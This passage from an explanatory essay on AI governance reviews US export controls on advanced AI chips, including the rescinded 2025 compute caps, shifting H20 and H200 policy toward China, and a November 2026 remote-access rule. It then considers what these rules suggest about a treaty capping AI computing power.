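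50,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed could complete a 10^25-operation training run in six days. The caps were therefore far too high to prevent runs that the proposals in the previous section would ban. They were meant to keep most advanced computing in the United States and allied countries.

The caps never took effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a new rule formally rescinded it only in November 2026, so the 2025 rule remained law for 22 months.

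Policy on sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 Washington blocked exports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and in July it said it would allow them again. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The January 2026 rule that followed limited sales to China and Macau to half the number of chips that went to American customers. This was a proportional ceiling of a kind, but it restricted yearly sales, not the number of chips China could hold.

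Beijing then restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, equal to more than half the number of chips Epoch AI attributes to China. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. The company had spent years fighting for the right to sell more to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

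The day before, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had released its replacement for the 2025 rule. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese companies from evading export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. That equals about 760 H100s, which would take just over a year to complete a 10^25 run. Computing power at linked sites counts towards a single total, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

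The rule took effect on 19 November and also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It may also not last. The announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed BIS to write the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Opponents could cite both facts in court to argue that BIS lacks that power now.

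### What export rules can show about a treaty

These rules are good evidence about the practical difficulties of a ceiling. When the United States restricted who could own chips, demand moved to countries where customers could rent them, and Washington took three years to close that gap clearly. Regulators also had to switch from counting chips that crossed a border to counting computing power that reached a particular customer, and treaty negotiators would face the same problem.

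The export controls also cost chip companies sales. Nvidia lobbied for months before the United States allowed H200 sales to China, and its chief executive argued that keeping American companies out of China would help Chinese competitors. A treaty ceiling would face similar lobbying from companies whose sales it limited. Within two years the American government adopted one set of limits, abandoned it, relaxed another and wrote a third, which is a poor sign for any ceiling that depended on stable American policy.

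But an export rule is a weak test of whether a treaty would last. The United States limited other countries' chips and not its own, so it could drop the rule without releasing a rival from any promise. Under a treaty, a president who abandoned the ceiling would also release China from it. The similar risk that other countries would resume testing has helped to keep the United States from testing nuclear weapons. Whether such a risk would protect a chip ceiling depends on which side expected to gain more from unlimited building, and the United States, with most of the chips, might expect that it would.

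China had no say in the American rules and had strong reason to work around them. Its refusal to import H200s it was allowed to buy suggests that it cares more about an independent supply than about having as many chips as possible now. Beijing might therefore accept a ceiling that let China develop its own chip industry, even if it were set well below the American total. But Washington would have to accept chip factories that could later help China break the ceiling.
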